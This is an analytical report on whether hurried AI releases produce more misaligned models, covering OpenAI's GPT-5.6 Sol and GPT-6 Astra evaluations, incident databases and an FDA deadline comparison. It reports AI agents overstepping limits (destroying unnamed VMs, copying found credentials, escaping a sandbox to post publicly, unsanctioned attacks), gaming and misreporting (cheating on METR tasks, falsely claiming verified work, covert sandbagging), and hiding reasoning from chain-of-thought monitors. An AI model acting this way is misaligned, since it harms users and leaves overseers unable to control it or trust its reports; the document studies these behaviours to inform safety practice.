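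### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 and made it generally available on July 9. The company used deployment simulation to forecast how Sol would behave as a coding agent. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour by Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

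In simulation, OpenAI found that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and saw no level 4 actions. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, so the simulation probably did not cause it. In one case, Sol ran a destructive cleanup of three virtual machines that the user had not named. In another, it edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. After someone challenged the claim, Sol found that its script had filled in the expected answer. In a third case, a remote job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to the remote machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised the search or the copying.

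OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings. A coding agent that keeps trying after a setback meets more restrictions that it might try to get around, but it is also more useful, which makes the persistence awkward to remove.

Sol was not worse at everything. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

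The 13-day preview did little to fix the fault in coding. OpenAI knew about the problem when the preview began, because METR's evaluation, published at that time, mentions incidents that OpenAI had shared, including more frequent attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. During the preview, OpenAI worked on safeguards against misuse. It described reducing the behaviour as a research priority for future models.

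### Cheating and METR's estimates

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. It exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

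The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Sol's cheating, a misaligned behavior, had made the capability test unreliable, so METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. From these it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. To fix the test, METR would have needed tasks on which cheating is harder, or instructions that discourage it, rather than another week with the same tasks. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

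METR nevertheless found the visible faults partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported them, which suggested to METR that the company would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gave some credit to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, because such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions.

This inference is reasonable but limited. A model that cheats openly is much easier to catch than one that hides its cheating, and the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also warned that it might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

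### What delayed GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. It would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for models that can attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached this level, and released the model on September 3.

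OpenAI said it delayed Astra because of what the model could do. In its accounts, the company does not report that Astra had failed an alignment test, and Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But alignment matters more in a model that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if it attacked systems on its own without authorisation.

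To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company responded to the risk of misalignment by demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and extending its monitoring. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

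Systems like these take time to build, so waiting was clearly useful here. They can limit the damage a misaligned model does, but they don't make the model better aligned.

The delay affected training as well as release. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the break-in and postponed a larger training run for future versions until August 28.

### How Astra compared with Sol

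OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned". Most of the results in its system card support the claim that it behaved better than Sol:

| Unwanted behaviour in testing | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Looks for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
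| Attacks planted systems outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Causes unintended harm in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | OpenAI |
| Receives a flag at level 3 or above in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| Falsifies data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research |

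After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in the hacking benchmark its agents had been working on at the time. It planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol attacked the off-limits system in 56% of runs according to OpenAI's first account, or 55.4% according to the system card, while Astra never attacked it.

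Astra left the planted systems alone in nearly every run, even though it solved only 1.3% of the problems. So an ability to solve them honestly doesn't explain why it rarely cheated.

OpenAI wrote the tests of automatic review and of warnings after it finished training Astra. It also did not create training tasks to imitate the planted systems, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This is fairly good evidence that Astra learned some general restraint instead of memorising the right response to a particular test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a rate of zero in these unusual conditions does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

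OpenAI normally gives its models a policy that tells them when to ask for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. In the workplace results, adding this policy cut Sol's rate of unintended harm from 18.8% to 8.0%, which closed about 70% of the gap between Sol's and Astra's rates without the policy. A company can add such instructions in almost no time, without retraining a model or postponing a launch.

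In the simulated coding work, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34 across the same 54,218 tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still made serious mistakes. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

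However, Sol is a weak baseline. It took serious unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so a model could improve on Sol without improving much on GPT-5.5. Running the same tests on all three models would be a fairer measure of progress.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Its reasoning was often shorter and sometimes nearly empty.

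Astra also had more control over its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving the models odd instructions for how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the history question it had to answer. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly.

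OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave in secret. The model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes avoided triggering the company's most urgent alerts while sabotaging simulated services. A monitor designed to miss as little as possible, with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly all of the sabotage. These tests measure what Astra can do on request, so they reveal little about how often it would hide something unprompted. But Transformer highlighted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

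This affects the comparison with Sol because OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' reasoning to detect misalignment in the simulated coding work. If Astra writes less down, the monitor may flag it less often even when it behaves just as badly. To explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the serious actions by Astra that it would have caught from Sol. That seems unlikely for deleted files or disabled safeguards, which the monitor can see directly. In OpenAI's separate monitoring tests, Astra's actions and answers also revealed more than Sol's did. Missing that many is more plausible for deception, where the monitor may need evidence of what the model intended.

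The result with the planted systems is more robust because an attack leaves evidence whatever the model writes. Astra could have held back because it suspected a trap, but OpenAI found that when it reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the problem was deliberately impossible. Only Sol also wrote about how the trap worked.

Even so, Astra resembles the case METR had warned about, a model with far fewer visible faults. It might have become better behaved, better at hiding bad behaviour, or both. OpenAI's results suggest that its behaviour did improve at least somewhat, but they cannot rule out concealment.

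### Two outside tests

The extra weeks from the delay went mainly to OpenAI rather than to outside testers. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a version with readable reasoning. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

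The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release, in response to recent incidents in which models had gone beyond their instructions during hacking tests. According to OpenAI, 19 such incidents occurred in one of AISI's own exercises, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a new test in which other AI models simulated the entire setting, so nothing Astra did could cause real harm. With its cyber filters off, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. Sol had behaved worse than Astra in OpenAI's test with planted systems.

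Both results could be right, because OpenAI planted two services close to the assigned problem, while AISI's model appeared to have internet access. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning a general rule about staying within its task. Instructions also mattered, since the attacks became very rare when AISI said more clearly that the internet was off limits.

Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. But the same doubt applies to tests in which Astra behaved well, so it does not justify dismissing only the unfavourable results. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

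OpenAI's system card summarises AISI's findings, including the attacks, but the summary does not compare Astra with older models. AISI published that comparison on September 28, 25 days after the release.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

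Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The combination is worse than either fault alone, because users often depend on an agent's own report to learn that it has exceeded its scope.

OpenAI had seen both tendencies in Sol and had reported large improvements in Astra only weeks earlier. Better alignment in one model evidently does not guarantee it in the next, even when a company has just raised its standards. OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests on September 22, but a harder test is probably not the whole explanation, because Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, which suggests that both were given the same tests.

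The cancellation is a clear case of a developer finding misalignment and not releasing the model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Transformer's Jasper Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Another company could release a model with the same scores. No American or European law on frontier models requires developers to get permission before release, so Jackson's objection applies equally to models that companies do release. Moving the decision to a regulator would help only if the regulator could run the tests or check the results.

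Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed". OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. A company with that many new products can more easily drop one than a company that releases one major model a year.

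### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company might have repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, trained a different version, added stronger safeguards to a similar model, or accepted results that it had rejected in September. Whether the wait improved alignment depends on which of these it did.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking ability, so it does not help to choose between them. With safeguards off, both models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network. This shows how much damage GPT-6.2 Astra could do if it exceeded its authority, but not how likely it is to do so.

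The most useful evidence would be the November model's scores on the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, alongside GPT-6 Astra's scores. Without them, it is unclear what changed between the cancelled model and the released one, and the November launch does not prove that a few more weeks fixed the problem.

### Did the extra time make the difference?

By OpenAI's figures, Astra, which it delayed, behaved much better than the model it released promptly. Critics of rapid deployment would predict this, but at least part of the improvement cannot have come from the delay. OpenAI credits changes to Astra's pretraining data as well as more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Pretraining comes first, and OpenAI was already evaluating the model by August 7. The company also describes Astra as the result of several long-running alignment projects.

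The break-in also gave OpenAI a reason to train against unauthorised actions, tighten its requirements, and reassure the public that it had done so. A company under less scrutiny could have waited just as long but made fewer changes.

OpenAI also based some of its new tests on the failures of earlier models. A new model often looks better on such tests because its developer chose the situations in which the old ones did worst. AISI tested a different situation and got the opposite ranking.

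The case for a large improvement in Astra depends heavily on OpenAI, which designed and ran most of the tests in which Astra did better and published the results while it was launching the product. Two outside groups tested Astra's alignment. Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour proved little, and AISI found Astra worse than Sol in the one comparison it published. This does not make OpenAI's numbers wrong, and Astra also did better, by a very wide margin, in Apollo's own test of falsified labels.

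The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's standards may have mattered more than the time it had for testing. OpenAI knew before Sol's general release that the model tended to exceed its authority, but still released it. It found a similar fault in GPT-6.1 and cancelled the launch. GPT-6.1 may even have behaved better than Sol, since it could be worse than GPT-6 Astra and still improve on Sol. Jackson's summary that GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than "previous models" is evidence against this, but settling the question would require comparable scores. Either way, OpenAI needed enough time to run the tests and someone willing to act on the results.

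OpenAI could measure the effect of the delay much more directly. If it still has the August 7 version of Astra, it could run the same alignment tests on that version and the one it released on September 3. The two versions would differ only by the work done in those 27 days. Similar results would mean that Astra was already better aligned than Sol before the delay began.

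## Incident counts, and a natural experiment from drug approval

Three models from one company are too few to show whether models released in a hurry generally behave worse. Incident databases cover far more cases, and their totals have risen as companies have released models more often. But these totals are hard to interpret without knowing how much the models were used. A 1992 US law that set deadlines for drug reviewers allows a more direct comparison of hurried and unhurried decisions.

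### What the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, and that the 2025 count passed that total before the year ended.

An entry begins when someone submits a published source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor checks that it describes a specific event, that the harm or near harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and that no existing entry covers it. The editors do not decide whether the allegations are true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

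These rules let in many events unrelated to misalignment. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed five entries. In two, police officers reportedly used licence-plate readers to follow women they knew. In another, a man allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour, and in a fourth, an attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. Only the fifth involved a fault in the AI system itself. A medical note-taking program added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record.

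The rules also leave out some misalignment. An event usually doesn't count as near harm if a built-in safeguard stopped it, so the database would probably exclude Claude Fable 5.1's blocked attempts to get around restrictions.

Dates are another difficulty. One of the five entries is a late addition based on a news report from October 2022. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that such additions change the totals for past years. A product can also keep its name through many versions, so an entry about ChatGPT may not identify which release was at fault.

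Databases also differ in what counts as one incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in another incident monitor, but it covers a study that found nearly 700 cases.

### Collecting users' screenshots

That study came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. They then narrowed these down:

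1. The search found about 3.4 million posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library after he rejected its code.

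The researchers mainly checked the scoring rather than whether the incidents happened as described. Two experts scored 52 of the posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint score at 0.77. The model's result is respectable but slightly inflated, because the researchers chose Opus 4.6 as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts. They looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who posted them. Some screenshots may be fake, and some agents that deleted files may simply have misunderstood their instructions.

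Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growth in complaints about AI therefore doesn't easily explain the whole increase.

The centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the observatory's July count at more than 300, almost double June's. If the method stayed the same, June's count must have been well below the 319 of February and March, so the count has not risen steadily. The total for 2026 has passed 1,600, and most of this year's posts came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

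METR keeps a much smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. The list shows that this behaviour occurs outside tests, but not how often.

All of these collections probably miss most cases. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Those episodes may not meet the observatory's definition. But if the public sees only a small fraction of cases, a modest change in that fraction could change the count a lot.

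### How incidents can double while models improve

The number of incidents people report is the amount of use, multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour, multiplied by the share of cases that someone reports. The invented figures below show three ways for the count to double:

| | Agent sessions | Misbehaviour per million sessions | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
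| Second year: more use, better models | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more reporting | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year: worse models | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. In the case with better models, each session is half as likely to go wrong as before, so the models have not become more misaligned. The harm to users has still doubled, which matters to a government deciding how worried to be.

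Longer tasks further complicate incident counts. If an agent takes ten times as many actions in a session and misbehaves half as often per action, about five times as many sessions will include misbehavior.

The same reasoning applies to the 4.9-fold increase. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first filter reflects greater attention to the subject, an increase of about 2.9-fold remains. A tripling in people's use of agents over the five months would be enough to account for it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave could each explain the rise, and that they cannot separate these explanations without knowing the total number of interactions. Developers have much better data on this. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-5.4's replies, so it could report the number of faults per 100,000.

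The increase also coincided with a run of launches, including new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One of the launches was OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents. People who used it to give existing models access to their email could have caused more incidents even if no company had released a new model, so the timing is not clear evidence against frequent releases.

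### What a study of testing time would need

Even a reliable rise in the rate of misbehaviour would not show that short testing caused it. To find out, researchers would have to compare models that developers tested for different lengths of time. The AI Incident Database has no field for testing time, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not collect data on it, so neither can support that comparison.

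A suitable dataset would record when each model was tested, how many hours testers spent on it, how much and in what ways people used it, and which faults emerged in a fixed period after release, such as 90 days. Companies seldom publish the test dates. Someone would also have to search equally hard for faults in every model, or the most popular models would look the worst.

The small number of releases is a serious obstacle. Suppose severe faults emerge after 5% of unhurried releases and 15% of hurried ones. Researchers would need about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three companies each released a model every month, collecting that many would take nearly eight years. Measuring faults per million sessions, instead of recording only whether a severe fault emerged, could considerably reduce the number of releases needed.

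Companies may also spend the longest testing the models that worry them most, which would make long testing look harmful. The best comparisons would therefore come from delays caused by something outside the company. For example, the US government's request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI 13 more days before general release. But the government chooses models partly for their hacking ability, so researchers would need to compare the delayed models with others of similar capability.

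### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval comes closer to such a study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no review deadlines until the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies pay it fees and it promises prompt decisions in return. By 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. Fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviewing new drugs that year.

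In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with other drugs. They counted a severe safety problem if a drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent warning on its label. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and the researchers published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of percentages, from which the odds ratios below follow:

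| Version | Problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | About 5.3 |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | About 3.4 |

The odds of a problem are its probability divided by the probability of no problem. In the corrected data, the odds are about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) near the deadline and about 0.05 (0.05/0.95) at other times. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same in both periods.

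The corrected result is still substantial, but it rests on only about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 others. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.5 to 8. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to about 2 and would no longer be statistically significant. Data quality therefore matters a great deal, and both sides made mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too, and put the raw data online.

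The FDA also rejected the explanation. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug regulation, told reporters that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse approval, according to CTV News. The agency could indeed meet a deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter replied that the deadlines were a proxy for pressure to approve. The drugs approved just before their deadlines included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

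A more serious weakness is that drugs do not reach the deadline at random. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and argue about doubtful ones until time runs out. The doubtful drugs would then cause more problems later even if the deadline did no harm.

### Later studies

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. It also matched drugs with similar characteristics to estimate the effect of the deadline. Matching helps with the problem of doubtful drugs only as far as the records capture what made a drug doubtful.

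Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the harm might arise late in a review, when officials have to settle the wording of the label and a plan for managing the drug's risks. A deadline may leave them too little time to do this. The researchers acknowledge that deadlines could still do more good than harm if they speed up decisions enough.

*Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticized the 2012 study. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's published response to the 2008 study. He also worked with Begosh, Goldsmith and others on *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black box warnings.

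That result conflicts with the claim that faster review made drugs less safe overall, but it doesn't rule out harm near the deadline. The 1992 law set deadlines for the FDA but also gave it money for staff. The extra staff could have kept drugs just as safe on average, even if reviews finished close to the deadline were worse.

### From drugs to AI models

The most useful lesson for AI is probably that a faster process differs from a last-minute decision. A company that plans a shorter schedule and adds testers and computing power resembles the FDA after 1992, and its reviews need not get worse on average. But when a company compresses the final review to meet a set launch date, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it resembles the FDA in the last weeks before a deadline.

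The odds ratio of 3.4 does not carry over to AI because the two kinds of review differ too much, and both of the main differences could make a deadline more harmful in AI. The FDA judges companies' products, while an AI company judges its own and loses sales if it waits. Drug companies also complete their main trials before the FDA's review period starts, so the deadline mostly limits how long officials have to interpret the evidence. An AI company's launch date can limit the time for both collecting evidence and interpreting it.

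A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain an AI model or restore an older version within days. This can shorten the harm from a fault that testers missed, but an update can also introduce a fault that was absent from the version they tested, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better until it ends, which a drug cannot do. Extending a drug trial is therefore generally more informative than extending a test that the model recognises.

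## The case for early release, and harm that comes before release

Two assumptions that let regulators hold back drugs are doubtful for AI models. The first is that trials reveal much of what users will experience, and the second is that an unreleased product harms nobody. OpenAI argues that real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find, so holding a model back also carries a safety risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so postponing a launch would not have prevented the attack.

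### Learning from real use

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" if AI develops gradually. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. In that case, developers could only prepare by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to withhold its early model GPT-2 at first. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safer. OpenAI says that releasing them one by one, which it calls iterative deployment, also gives society time to adapt.

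OpenAI's early evidence that real use is informative came from GPT-3 and Codex. After giving outside developers access to such models for two years, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that real use had exposed weaknesses in its tests. This is good evidence, but it mostly concerns what people do with models, not what models do unasked.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving misalignment in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored the model's actions. In one task, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission.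 Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted the results on a public website.

OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of persistence. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company rated what they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

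The case shows that real work can reveal faults that tests miss. But these faults appeared before OpenAI released the model, when a limited group of employees used it under close monitoring. This supports trying a model on real work before trusting it, which a company can do without an early launch. Some faults will still appear only after public release, when a much greater variety of people use the model.

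### Small steps and short tests

OpenAI argues, in part, that releasing models in small steps keeps each surprise small. If a company's models improve at a steady rate, each monthly release brings a twelfth of the change that a yearly release would. Because less changes between releases, a new fault also has fewer possible causes.

This argument supports frequent releases, but not short tests. A company could release a model every month and still test each one for three months, as long as it had the staff and computing power to test three at once. The drawback is that its best model would always be about three months ahead of anything the public had seen.

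A small improvement in ability can also change a model's behaviour a lot, as happened with OpenAI's supposedly subtle update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The claim about society is harder to test. People have clearly learned something about chatbots by using them, but institutions adapt slowly. A hospital that takes six months to evaluate a model will finish after several newer ones have replaced it. Frequent releases give people earlier experience of AI but less time with each version, and it is unclear which matters more.

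### What outsiders can examine

Holding models back can also leave the public debating outdated systems. Apollo Research warns that the most advanced AI may exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build it. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research while "sheltered from external oversight". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. A law based on last year's public models could fail to account for what such agents can do.

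Release does narrow this gap. Researchers who have no relationship with the developer can then test the model and publish what they find without asking permission, which outside testers who depend on the company's goodwill can't do.

But customers see only part of a model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders investigating serious misbehaviour would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ordinary public access lets them do at most the first of these.

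A company can also provide deeper access without a release. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The worry about a gap is therefore a stronger argument for regular outside inspection than for early launches. But if companies refuse inspection, release may be the only way for outsiders to learn much about their models.

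### When learning by release works

Iterative deployment works best when people notice a fault, the developer can undo it, and the fix comes before the next model has the same problem. The GPT-4o update met these conditions fairly well. Users noticed that the model was flattering them, and OpenAI restored the old version within days.

A model that conceals its misbehaviour fails the first condition. Millions of users add little information if the model tells each of them that it completed a task and they cannot check. Developers can look for concealment in the chain of thought, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", as Kahn reports.

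Fixing a fault does not always undo its effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted in public, but other people had already seen them. Six later record-setting submissions to the same benchmark cited them, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The leaked material was a harmless improvement in training methods. If it had been a private dataset or an attack tool, the withdrawal would have come too late to keep it from spreading.

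The third condition depends on how often a company releases models. Suppose a company needs three weeks of use to recognise a fault, two weeks to find the cause, and four weeks to retrain and retest the model. If it releases a model every four weeks, two more models will go out before the fix is ready. In one real case, OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, yet the behaviour was three times as common in that model as in GPT-5.2.

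Early release can be unfair even when all three conditions hold. The people harmed by a fault may not be the ones who benefit from what the developer learns, and many never agreed to take part in a test. A developer can reduce this unfairness by starting with informed volunteers, but not for people harmed by a model they don't use.

### Open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall the model once it is released. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't monitor the copies people run, find out how many exist, or make anyone switch to the new version. Some people will also retrain the model. OpenAI's statement on safety advises developers to consider, before sharing weights, how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

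Retraining of published weights is mainly a misuse problem, but every copy also carries the model's own harmful behavior, often into products whose makers have no system for detecting it. Rushing the release is therefore riskier than it is for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. An extra month of tests before publishing the weights is the developer's last chance to fix problems in every copy.

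Open weights have a large advantage for research because outsiders can examine a model's internal activity and retrain it, which they usually cannot do with a closed model. The auditing experiments on Llama and the studies of Gemma's natural mistakes depended on this access. Publishing weights therefore does the most to narrow the gap in access between companies and outsiders, but it also removes the ability to undo a mistake. A developer could get some of both benefits by offering a model through its own servers for several months and publishing the weights only after correcting the faults that emerged.

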